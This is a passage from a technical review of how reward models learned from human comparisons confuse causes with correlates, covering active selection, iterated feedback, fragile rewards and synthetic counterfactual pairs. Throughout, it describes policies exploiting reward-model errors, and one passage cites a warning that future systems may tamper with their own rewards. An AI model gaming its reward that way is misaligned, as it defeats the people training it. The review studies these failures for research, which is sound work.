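A small calculation shows why separate representation could matter. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from the bird and the background, each of which points towards either land or water. If it gives each a weight of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, it is 95 per cent confident when they agree and undecided when they conflict, so selecting the least confident cases picks out the mismatched images. If it gives the background a weight of 3 and the bird none, it is 95 per cent confident in both cases, and mismatched images are no more likely to be selected than any others.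 Selection by uncertainty can therefore correct a model that relies partly on the correlate, but may never correct one that relies on it completely.

The results of Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues fit this picture better than their warning about uncertainty might suggest. On their coloured digits, selecting the most uncertain images still beat random selection, which never reached 70 per cent accuracy on the worst group. On real tissue slides from five hospitals, their source-based method needed 66 labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy on the worst hospital, compared with 370 for selecting the most uncertain slides and 464 for equal sampling.

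Comparisons of trajectories are a harder case than photographs of birds, because a reward model can also be undecided when two trajectories are about equally good.

### Using existing answers better

A learner may not need new answers if the dataset already contains the rare evidence. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Gupta, Rudner and colleagues trained policies from fixed recordings in which every step already had a reward. They changed only how often training revisited each step, prioritizing steps where an ensemble's value estimates disagreed or the prediction error was large.

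In a simulated traffic task, a tile flashed yellow whenever the vehicle in front had stopped. An agent that obeyed the tile instead of the traffic light would have acted correctly on 98 per cent of the recorded steps. With ordinary sampling, the tile made learning take four times as many training steps. Active sampling removed nearly all of this delay. Another test used 6,000 recordings of a maze with the goal in the top-right corner and 200 with the goal at a random place. Active sampling halved the training time in this test but led to a similar final score.

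The gain was larger in Enduro, an Atari racing game, when the researchers displayed the previous action on the screen. The final score was about 40 per cent higher than with ordinary sampling, and active sampling with 70 per cent of the data beat ordinary sampling with all of it. They chose Enduro after testing 20 Atari games, only a few of which showed this kind of confusion, so the result applies more to confused agents than to typical ones.

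Gupta and colleagues also separated the effect of better uncertainty estimates from the effect of a larger learner. A small ensemble learned faster when its training data was selected using a larger ensemble's disagreement, and the larger ensemble learned more slowly on data selected using the smaller one's. Better uncertainty estimates therefore seem to make active sampling more effective.

These experiments concern policies trained on correct rewards, but a developer could likewise train a reward model more often on old comparisons where its error is high, without taking more of raters' time. However, the error can also be high because a rater answered wrongly. Human comparisons contain many such mistakes, and training on them more often would make the reward model worse.

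### Reward models for language

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested active selection on real human comparisons of text summaries. From a pool of 92,858 comparisons, the learner repeatedly drew 16 at random and obtained the human answer for the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 answers. Accuracy did not improve significantly over random selection, whether the learner selected by a single model's uncertainty, the disagreement of an ensemble, or the highest reward predicted by a randomly chosen ensemble member.

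To see why, Gleave and Irving created an artificial rater whose exact answer probabilities they knew. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its error. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, at which point disagreement explained about 13 per cent of the variation in error. Every member had started from the same pretrained language model, and Gleave and Irving suspect this left the members too similar.

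Pretraining therefore seems to help in one study and hurt in the other, but the studies differ in more than their data. Tamkin and colleagues used a single model's confidence, so they didn't need diverse ensemble members. Their labels were also clear, whereas people often disagree about which summary is better, and the noisiest comparisons look the most uncertain. Mismatched images made up half of the Waterbirds test set, while Gleave and Irving measured overall accuracy on summaries, which would barely change if a model stopped relying on a correlate that is usually right. Gleave and Irving's result is therefore good evidence that selection did not reduce the number of labels needed, but much weaker evidence about causal confusion. They also note that new pairs of summaries might have been more informative than any in their fixed pool.

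Saving labels could still reduce confusion indirectly. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The people who ran it blamed time pressure, which led raters to use copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If well-chosen comparisons allowed a smaller dataset, raters could spend longer on each one.

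More recent work on language models has been more successful at saving labels. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules using three language models and two datasets of helpful and harmless responses. D-optimality, applied to the features in the last layer of the reward network, outperformed the other rules across models and batch sizes. This classical rule picks the batch of comparisons whose Fisher information matrix has the largest determinant. It worked best with small batches and frequent retraining.

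In principle, D-optimality favours comparisons that break a correlation. For two features whose differences have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, and with equally unpredictable answers, the determinant is proportional to $1-\rho^2$. It falls from 1 at zero correlation to 0.19 at 0.9, so adding pairs in which the features conflict raises the determinant. But the last layer has to represent the two features separately, and the rule weights each comparison by how unpredictable its answer is under the current model. If a confused model assigns 95 per cent probability to one answer for a conflicting pair, that pair gets only about a fifth of the weight of one with even odds.

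Shen and colleagues did not measure whether the rule reduced reliance on correlates. An existing reward model provided all the answers and also served as the standard of success. They checked how closely the new model's rankings matched those of the existing model, and how highly the existing model scored the response that the new model ranked first among 500. Picking the best of 500 puts some optimisation pressure on the reward. But if the existing model gives long responses higher scores for no good reason, a new model that does the same will still do well on these measures.

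Theoretical work has mostly had the same aim. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes active learning as choosing comparisons to make the estimated reward more accurate within a labelling budget. It adds that many methods rely on local approximations whose quality for deep networks has not been studied enough. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves bounds on the number of labels its algorithm needs, but leaves open how the reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it.

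In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues choose tied comparisons, in which neither response is better, based on how much each comparison would change the model's reliance on spurious features.

The correlated training sets that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew from UltraFeedback could be used to test this directly for language models. An active learner and a random one could each choose 2,000 comparisons from the set with a correlation of 0.9. Their accuracy on opposed pairs would show whether active selection had reduced the confusion or only the number of labels needed.

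## Does collecting feedback on each new policy correct the reward?

Feedback on each new policy usually improves that policy, but the reward model may still be wrong about behaviour that the policy doesn't produce. In iterative collection, developers train a policy on the current reward model, ask raters to compare examples of the policy's behaviour, refit the reward model and repeat. This can supply evidence that a fixed pool of recordings lacks, because a policy that exploits an error in the reward produces recordings that show the error. Most of the experiments favour the method, but in one the policy was still poor after 50 rounds.

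### One round with the feeding robot

Suppose every recorded spoon movement stops at the mouth or in front of it. The reward model has learned signed distance, at one point per centimetre, and the arm can reach 20 cm behind the mouth. One round then goes as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning finds that stopping 20 cm behind the mouth scores +20, against 0 at the mouth, so the policy overshoots every time.
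2. The developers record an overshoot and pair it with an old recording that stops at the mouth.
3. The rater prefers the stop at the mouth.
4. The developers add this answer to the data and refit the reward model. Signed distance gave the answer a probability of about two in a billion, while absolute distance made it almost certain, so the refitted model moves towards absolute distance.

Unlike active selection, collecting feedback on each new policy works even if every member of an ensemble uses signed distance, because the comparison comes up as soon as the policy goes behind the head.

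One answer doesn't fully correct the reward, however. The old recordings fit any reward that peaks at the mouth or behind it. If the rater makes no mistakes, the new answer shows only that the peak is nearer to the mouth than to the point 20 cm behind it, so the peak could still be almost 10 cm behind. If training always picks the worst reward that still fits the data, the next policy stops almost 10 cm behind the mouth, the next answer lowers the limit to 5 cm, and after five rounds the error is below 1 cm. Real rewards have many inputs, and after an error in one is corrected, the policy may still exploit an error in another.

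For feedback to correct an error in the reward model, the policy must also reach situations where the error occurs. Otherwise, the error remains but does no harm until another policy reaches those situations.

Raters also have to see the error in a comparison that exposes it. A clip of one or two seconds may show the spoon approaching the mouth but not the overshoot. If both trajectories stop 20 cm behind the mouth, the rater has no preference between them, so the developers need to pair new behaviour with old behaviour or with different new behaviour.

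Finally, the new answers need enough weight in training, or they will be treated as noise among the old ones. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This stops a careless answer from distorting the reward, but it also limits how much a correct answer can change it. Under this assumption, signed distance gives the rater's answer a probability of 5 per cent instead of two in a billion, so that answer is much weaker evidence against it.

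### Early tests in simulated robots and games

Christiano and colleagues compared asking questions throughout training with asking them all at the beginning. They used 700 simulated answers per run for robot tasks and 5,500 for Atari games. Reward models that learned only from early questions did poorly, and maximising their rewards sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

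An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad and little that winning one is good. They also lacked skilled play altogether, because they came from policies that had barely started learning. The fixed datasets of Tien and colleagues included an expert's behaviour, so the Pong result doesn't show that iterative collection would beat a dataset of that kind.

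The timing of the questions is a compromise, since asking early improves the initial reward model and asking later allows corrections. Christiano and colleagues made the rate of questions inversely proportional to the number of training steps so far. Each doubling of the training time therefore gets the same number of questions. For example, they asked as many between one and two million steps as between two and four million.

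Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games, with up to 500 comparisons before training and 6,300 during it. They found that collecting feedback on each new policy works badly when the policy doesn't explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. If the policy never reaches the parts of a game that matter, its clips look much alike, and raters can't convey much by choosing between them.

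Their solution was to start by training the policy to imitate recordings of a human player. In Q\*bert, the policy played better with these demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations did not help in every game, and in Enduro, where the human expert played relatively poorly, they made the result worse.

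### Iterated feedback for language models

Iterative collection has since become common in training language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the practice in that field to a 2022 project on a helpful and harmless assistant. The assistant's developers adopted it because their reward model had too little data on high-scoring responses.

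*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) studies the training of language models on preferences in terms of coverage. Fresh responses could matter because training can make a rare style common. Suppose the reward model overrates a style that appears in 1 in 10,000 of a model's responses. About 1 in 5,000 random pairs then compares this style with an ordinary response. If training raises the style's share to half of all responses, about half of the new policy's pairs make that comparison. This shift takes a KL divergence of only about 4 if nothing else changes. A few hundred new comparisons could therefore provide more evidence about the style than a million from the original model.

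How much should further rounds help? *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives an answer from a formula for a single round. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. In a single round, the true reward after moving a distance $d$ is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to experiments. The reward rises at first and then falls as the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Now split the same distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

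$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The benefit of iteration is $\beta d \log k$, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Iteration does not reduce errors in the $\alpha$ term, such as those that occur because choosing the highest score also selects for random error. The formula must also fail for very large $k$, because the paper expects the underlying law to break down at very short distances.

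Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of feedback collection and retraining on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each round they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. A much larger reward model replaced human raters and defined the true reward. Over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true one falls, generally shrank from round to round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four.

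Fresh comparisons helped even without more data. When each reward model learned only from the latest round, so that the amount of data stayed constant, the fourth round was still far better than the first. The true score fell below zero in the first round once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds, which also increased the amount of data, gave the best results.

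The most reliable starting point for each round's policy was the original model, which was then trained on the improved reward. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, although the reward model was learning from newer data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied after prolonged optimisation. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

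These results fit the predicted slowdown but don't test the formula directly, because it adds up the distances from successive rounds, whereas the most successful policies started over each round. Continuing to train the same policy is closer to the formula's assumptions, and might work if each round stopped before over-optimisation began.

The simulated rater is a limitation, as it was in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, because the smaller reward model can do well by copying the larger one's mistakes. The results show that iteration brings a learned reward closer to the rater's judgements on the responses the policy produces.

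*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), a study of counselling responses, found a related benefit without repeated rounds. When two Llama 3 models were trained on a fixed preference dataset, their win rates rose and then fell. The win rates were steadier when the comparisons involved responses that the model had generated itself before training. For the larger model, however, the result only roughly matched the best point reached with the fixed dataset, which a developer could also get by stopping training at the right time.

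### Fifty rounds that did not help

Tien and colleagues report a contrary result in an appendix, where they applied iterative collection to misidentified rewards. They trained a reward model and a policy on recorded trajectories, as in their main experiments, and then ran 50 further rounds. In each round they recorded 10 trajectories from the latest policy, paired each with every original recording and with the other nine, and labelled the pairs. They added these labels to the dataset, then trained the reward model for another 10 passes through the data, and the policy for another 100 iterations. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy's true reward and success stayed poor.

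This is surprising because the experiment seems to meet most of the conditions for success. The labels came from the true reward and covered whole trajectories, so no rater could have missed the error. The experiment also compared each new trajectory with every original one, including the expert's.

The new comparisons might have been too few to matter among the old ones. The numbers make this doubtful for any of the three dataset sizes that the researchers used in the paper:

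| Original trajectories | Original comparisons | Added per round | New share after 1 round (%) | New share after 50 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 445 | 36 | 97 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 1,245 | 15 | 90 |
| 324 | 52,326 | 3,285 | 6 | 76 |

Even with the largest dataset, new comparisons outnumbered old ones from the 16th round on. By the end, the 500 new trajectories also outnumbered the 324 original ones. Dilution by the old data could have slowed the first few rounds, but it is a poor explanation for failure after 50 rounds.

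The policy updates may have been too short. The paper also uses "iterations" for the million single steps of the initial training. If the word means the same here, all 50 rounds added only 5,000 steps, or 0.5% of the initial training, and the policy could hardly have changed. If an iteration is instead one cycle of the training software, the listed settings give 40,000 steps per round for Reacher and 1.92 million for Feeding and Itch Scratching. Short updates could then explain the result for Reacher but not for the other two tasks.

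The policy may also have been stuck. It had already spent a million steps optimising a faulty reward when the new labels arrived. A policy that has settled into spinning the arm may rarely try to reach for the target, so it collects little experience of the better behaviour even if the reward model now scores that behaviour higher. The language-model results make this explanation more plausible, because a policy there also failed to recover when training continued from an over-optimised version. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, corrections arrived from early in training, before the policy could settle into one mistake.

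Alternatively, the reward model may have improved, but each correction led the policy to a different error. True performance could then stay poor for many rounds even though every round removed an error.

Three checks would help distinguish these explanations. If the updated reward model ranks the latest policy's trajectories below the expert's, the reward has improved and policy training is at fault. Restarting the policy from scratch on the updated reward would show whether it had been stuck. If the bad behaviour changes from round to round, the policy is probably moving from one error to another. Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and still list iterative methods among the possible remedies. Their result is a good reason not to assume that iteration will repair a reward after a policy has fully exploited it, but it is weaker evidence against asking for feedback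 from the start.

### A good policy with a fragile reward

Even when iteration produces a good policy, training another policy on the same reward model may not work. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new, randomly initialized policy on it. They note that Ibarz and colleagues had run a similar test on Atari and found that a frozen reward can fail to produce the right behaviour even though the original policy behaved well.

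In their main experiment, a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to run forward. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied the original policy's total training from one million to eight million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. At each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. The longer the original policy had trained, the better it ran, but the worse the new policies did.

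The likely reason is the mix of clips in the comparisons. With longer training, the original policy soon became good, so most of its clips showed high-reward behaviour. With shorter training, the clips ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a dataset of mostly high-reward clips gives the reward model little information about how to get from bad running to good running. The original policy no longer needs that information, but a new policy does because it starts with random movements.

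They found a different problem in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so the data barely covered the outer one, and single reward networks sometimes scored places there highly. Some new policies trained on these rewards earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks solved the problem in this environment because it lowered the highest scores outside the data. Averaging made little difference to the original policies, so a developer who watched only those would not have noticed the improvement.

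The HalfCheetah result may not be general, because longer training didn't cause the same damage in a second, simpler grid world, and the rewards in these experiments were very simple. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for the policy trained alongside it is a way to learn policies, with the reward as a training aid. That may be all a developer needs, unless they later want to train a different or more capable system on the same reward.

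More recent results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an existing proxy reward, then trains new policies on the repaired reward from different random starting points. These policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when a policy was trained for much longer than those used in the repair, so the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps. Repeated feedback corrects the reward errors that policies can exploit with a given amount of training, but longer training may expose others.

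### Questions about current behaviour

Developers who collect feedback on each new policy must still choose which recordings of its behaviour to show raters. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that active selection often fails because it chooses behaviour with little relevance to the current policy. Many algorithms store a large amount of past behaviour and pick the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. In a simple task where an agent crosses a square to reach a goal, these pairs often came from places the current policy no longer visited. Raters' answers about them may have improved the reward model overall, but were of little use for the policy's next steps.

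Their alternative asks about random pairs of clips from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. The policy also draws half of its training experience from this recent behaviour, so it learns most where the reward model has just improved. With the same number of simulated answers, the method clearly outperformed two established algorithms on all six locomotion tasks and did well on three tasks with a robot arm. The method also cuts each labelled clip into many shorter training examples, but separate tests showed that asking about recent behaviour helped without this step.

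Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from all past behaviour. Performance fell, which suggests that sampling more broadly hurts when answers are scarce. Their tasks had no planted correlate, though, so the experiments show faster learning but don't test whether causal confusion decreased. Comparing random pairs of recent trajectories could even hide a confused reward. If the feeding robot's last ten attempts all stop 20 cm behind the mouth, no comparison among them reveals that stopping at the mouth is better.

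These results are compatible with McKinney and colleagues' finding that learned rewards can be fragile, because Hu and colleagues judged each method by the policy it produced, not by whether its reward could train another policy. A developer who will discard the reward model after training can ask nearly all the questions about the current policy's behaviour. A developer who plans to reuse the reward model, or to keep optimising against it, also needs comparisons that include early policies and failed attempts, even if this slows the current policy's learning.

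## Can comparisons be built to separate a cause from its correlate?

Comparisons can be built to separate a cause from its correlate if someone can change one feature of a behaviour and leave the rest alone. For example, a developer whose recordings contain no small red box can make a recording with one and ask a rater to compare it with a recording of a small blue box. Researchers have built such comparisons for simulated robots by generating trajectories from a model of the environment, and for language models by rewriting responses or pairing them in new ways. Both approaches have improved learned rewards in tests. The language-model methods are open to more doubt because a rule or another language model, rather than a rater, usually supplies the answers.

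A pair that differs in only one feature directly tests whether that feature affects the rater's preference, as a controlled experiment would. If the rater consistently prefers one of the two, that feature must be the cause.

Such pairs also make better use of raters' time. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the information about how to split the weight between them was 0.1 per comparison. If half the comparisons instead differ by one standard deviation in only the first feature, and the other half by the same amount in only the second, the figure rises to 0.5 (again ignoring how predictable the answers are). Each answer then provides as much of this information as five ordinary ones.

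### Length and correctness in four cells

Suppose that in some dataset the correct answers are all long and the wrong ones all short. A developer takes one question and writes four answers to it, crossing the two features: short and wrong, long and wrong, short and correct, long and correct. Give the short wrong answer a reward of zero. Correctness adds $c$, length adds $l$, and an answer that is both gets a further $k$:

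$$r = c\,C + l\,L + k\,C L,$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and $L$ is 1 for a long one. Let the true values be $c=2$, $l=0$ and $k=0.5$. Length is then worthless in itself, but a correct answer gains a little from a fuller explanation. The Bradley-Terry formula gives:

| Comparison | What differs | Gap in reward | First answer wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct, short wrong | Both | $c+l+k = 2.5$ | 92 |
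| Short correct, short wrong | Correctness | $c = 2$ | 88 |
| Long correct, long wrong | Correctness | $c+k = 2.5$ | 92 |
| Long wrong, short wrong | Length | $l = 0$ | 50 |
| Long correct, short correct | Length | $l+k = 0.5$ | 62 |
| Short correct, long wrong | Both, in opposite directions | $c-l = 2$ | 88 |

The original dataset contains only the first kind of comparison, which gives the sum of the three effects. A reward of 2.5 for length and nothing for correctness fits it perfectly. With all four cells, comparing the two short answers gives $c$, comparing the two wrong answers gives $l$, and comparing the two correct answers then gives $k$. The comparison of the two long answers can be used as a check. If the correct answer won only 70 per cent of the time there, when the other comparisons imply 92 per cent, either the rewriting changed something else or the formula describes the raters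 badly.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt a measure for this from research on text, the average marginal component effect. It is the probability that a response with some feature beats one without it when the two match on everything else, averaged over the other features. A value of 50 per cent means the feature has no effect. The measure is 90 per cent for correctness, counting short and long answers equally, and 56 per cent for length. The result depends on the weights the analyst chooses for the average. The figure for length would be 50 per cent if the policy's answers were all wrong and 62 per cent if they were all correct.

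A full crossing soon takes a lot of work, since ten two-level features make 1,024 cells. If the features don't interact, one base answer and ten variants are enough. But adding cells won't separate length from a third feature that always comes with it. If the developer's long answers are also more formal, the effect credited to length includes the effect of formality.

### Imagined trajectories

Anyone can write a short correct answer, but a robot's trajectory has to obey physics. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, deal with this by searching a model of the environment for trajectories worth asking about. They call the method ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It has four steps:

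1. Record some behaviour, without any ratings, and fit a model of how situations begin and how each action changes them.
2. Search the model for trajectories that do well on a stated criterion.
3. Ask the rater to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and refit an ensemble of four reward networks.
4. Repeat until the rater is satisfied, and only then let the agent act.

The search maximises

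$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is the criterion, $p(\tau)$ is how likely the model considers the trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. There are four criteria. The last column applies them to a feeding robot whose reward networks have all learned signed distance.

| Criterion | What it is meant to find | What it would find for the feeding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the networks | Cases where an answer would change the reward | Nothing useful, because the networks agree |
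| High predicted reward | Behaviour that the networks overrate | The spoon far behind the head |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour that is rare in the data | The spoon far out in front |
| Distance from everything already rated | Gaps in the data | The spoon somewhere unusual, such as above the head |

Searching for behavior with high predicted reward is the most useful of these methods against causal confusion, because it works even when every network relies on the same correlate. The search finds roughly what a fully trained policy would do, so the rater can object to it before a real robot arm carries it out.

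In one of the experiments, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. From a few demonstrations, the networks extrapolated that continuing past the goal was good, the same mistake the feeding robot made. The first reward-maximising queries went to the far corner, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and these labels corrected the error. The finished reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Reward models that learned only from behaviour in the training environment recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

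Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this contrast by starting the agent far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. When they tested in the training environment instead, synthetic queries did no better than real trajectories, and sometimes worse. The method therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the reward will later be used in situations that the recordings lack.

The other two tests were classifying handwritten digits and driving in a car-racing game, and ReQueST beat the same kind of baselines in both. But the environment model needs coverage too. For the digits, the researchers trained on 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, but used a generator trained on all ten digits. For navigation, they wrote the environment model by hand. The racing model was learned, but the training and test situations were the same. None of the three tests therefore shows what happens when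 the environment model's training data lacks the situations that matter. The method moves the need for coverage from rated data to unrated data, which is often easier to collect.

How realistic the trajectories needed to be depended on the task. Navigation worked only when the search could ignore the realism constraint $\lambda$ and place the agent anywhere. In the racing game, strictly realistic trajectories worked best, and the unconstrained search produced clips that nobody could interpret until the researchers started each one from a real state. The simulated users always gave the true label, however odd the clip, so these experiments couldn't show whether people could label such clips correctly.

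### The same method with human raters

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent sees an arena in first person, and its task is to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a network on the recordings to predict the next frames. Rating took only ten more hours. The first eight hours were spent on 500 imagined clips of random actions, and the other two on 200 clips that the researchers had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward. For each clip, the rater drew a curve showing how good each moment was.

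The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent acting at random. A standard reinforcement learner with the true reward ate all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by contractors as they explored. Removing the recordings of those mistakes did not significantly change how safe the agent was afterwards, even though the environment model then had no examples of falls to learn from. The raters had also given low scores when the agent merely came close to the edge. The method therefore relies to some extent on visible signs of approaching danger. Rahtz and colleagues note that these are missing when, for example, a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor.

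The type of feedback also mattered. When simple labels (good, unsafe, neutral) replaced curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. Even a pool of imagined clips can include too few examples of the most important event.

This is good evidence that people can judge synthetic behaviour in a fairly complex scene, but weaker evidence for the search criteria, because none of the four baselines left out the optimised clips. A hand-written bonus for eating an apple also supplied part of the reward. The method relies on raters recognising danger when they see it, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

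### Pairs of responses that differ in one factor

For language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ in a single latent factor, such as verbosity, and having raters choose between them. The learner would select pairs for which its estimate of the factor's effect is most uncertain, and the developer would balance the pairs across groups of raters. This would supply the rare combinations that latent positivity requires. They call the approach infeasible without a generator that can change one factor on request. They suggest it as a research direction and don't test it.

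Several groups have tested a related method that takes less work, which enlarges an existing dataset with artificial pairs and labels them automatically. *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this without writing any new text. It takes a prompt with its two responses and adds the responses to two other prompts drawn at random. The six responses make 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. A rule labels the other 14. In eight of them, only one response answers the prompt, and it wins. In the remaining six, neither response answers the prompt, and the label is a tie.

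Suppose winning responses in the original data often use bold type. In the new pairs, a bold winner from another prompt loses to a plain response that is on topic. Bold type then appears among the losers too, so it predicts the winner less reliably. The same happens with any other feature that is independent of the prompt, even one nobody has thought of. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, the longer response won about 60 per cent of the time, and the new pairs made the lengths of winners and losers much more similar.

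They started with 700,000 comparisons and ran an ordinary reward model on half of the artificial pairs. They kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, and ended up with 2.4 million training examples. The ordinary model must therefore have been that far off on about a third of the pairs it was run on, although a person could label most of them at a glance.

In the most direct test of causal confusion, the researchers planted a correlate by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 per cent of the winning responses. They trained both kinds of reward model on this data, then had each pick the best of 8 or 64 new responses after adding the phrase to some of them at random. The phrase affected RRM's choices less than the other model's.

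*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, short for causally robust reward modeling, which edits the text of responses. A language model lists the qualities that make a response good, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites responses to be better or worse in one of these while changing as little else as possible. After a check, each rewrite goes into the data paired with its original, with the better version marked as the winner.

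They also place pairs of responses under an unrelated question and label them ties. If $\Delta$ is the first response's lead in reward, a tie adds

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

to the training loss, where $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is the Bradley-Terry probability. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when one response leads by two points.

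### What improved on which test?

Both groups used RewardBench, a collection of comparisons in which one response is known to be better. Srivastava and colleagues also trained their own version of RRM on UltraFeedback instead of the larger mixture. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, Gemma-2-9B.

| RewardBench category | RRM, original test | RRM, repeated on UltraFeedback | Crome on UltraFeedback |
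|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.3 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Difficult chat | +14.0 | +7.4 | +8.7 |
| Safety | +5.4 | −2.8 | +9.7 |
| Reasoning | −4.0 | +1.4 | +8.5 |
| Average | +3.5 | +1.3 | +6.6 |

RRM improves performance on difficult chat in both tests, but its effects on safety and reasoning are each positive in one test and negative in the other, so they probably depend on the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning suffered because superficial features already have less effect on mathematics and code. Crome averaged higher than RRM in all six combinations of language model and model type that Srivastava and colleagues tried, although RRM scored higher on difficult chat in three of them.

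Liu and colleagues tested reward models under optimisation, which RewardBench doesn't do, by using each model to pick the best of 64 responses. With RRM in place of the ordinary model, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 41 to 63 per cent. The average response shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, a sign that the ordinary model had been rewarding length. In a similar test of Crome with 32 responses, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice 45 per cent of the time and the ordinary model's 22 per cent of the time, with ties in the rest.

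Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, but its accuracy still fell by about 20 per cent from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 22 per cent for RRM.

### When an edit changes something else

When a language model edits an answer to make it less accurate, it may also make it shorter. The new pair then compares a long correct answer with a short wrong one, which is the kind of comparison that caused the confusion. Randomly choosing which answers to edit would not help, because the edit itself changes the length. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are imperfect and change other features along with the intended one.

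To separate accuracy from length, the same two answers can be paired with an unrelated question. Neither answer is then relevant, so their difference in accuracy no longer counts, but their difference in length remains. Labeling the pair a tie trains the reward model to give length no credit.

This reply has a gap, and so does RRM. A reward could score every on-topic response above every off-topic one, give all off-topic responses equal scores, and add points for length only when a response is on topic. It would satisfy every label that RRM's rule assigns. Liu and colleagues prove that their data rule out a direct effect of superficial features, but in their scheme "length if on topic" counts as a legitimate signal because it depends on the prompt. The labels therefore don't exclude such a rule, though neural networks may well not learn it, and the benchmark gains suggest that they mostly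 don't.

A pair of on-topic answers that are equally correct but differ in length would exclude it, and the two-by-two design includes such a pair. Srivastava and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote the losing response to match the winner's substance but keep its own style, and labelled the two a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, where on-topic responses vary superficially, while the unrelated-question version did best on RewardBench. One would expect this pattern if each kind of tie closed a different gap.

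*DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules, instead of free rewriting by a language model, to substitute and normalise surface cues while preserving the main content of the winning response. These edits should have fewer side effects, but they can only change cues simple enough for a rule to handle. The method's tests use reward models built on two sizes of the Qwen3 language model.

### Naming the features

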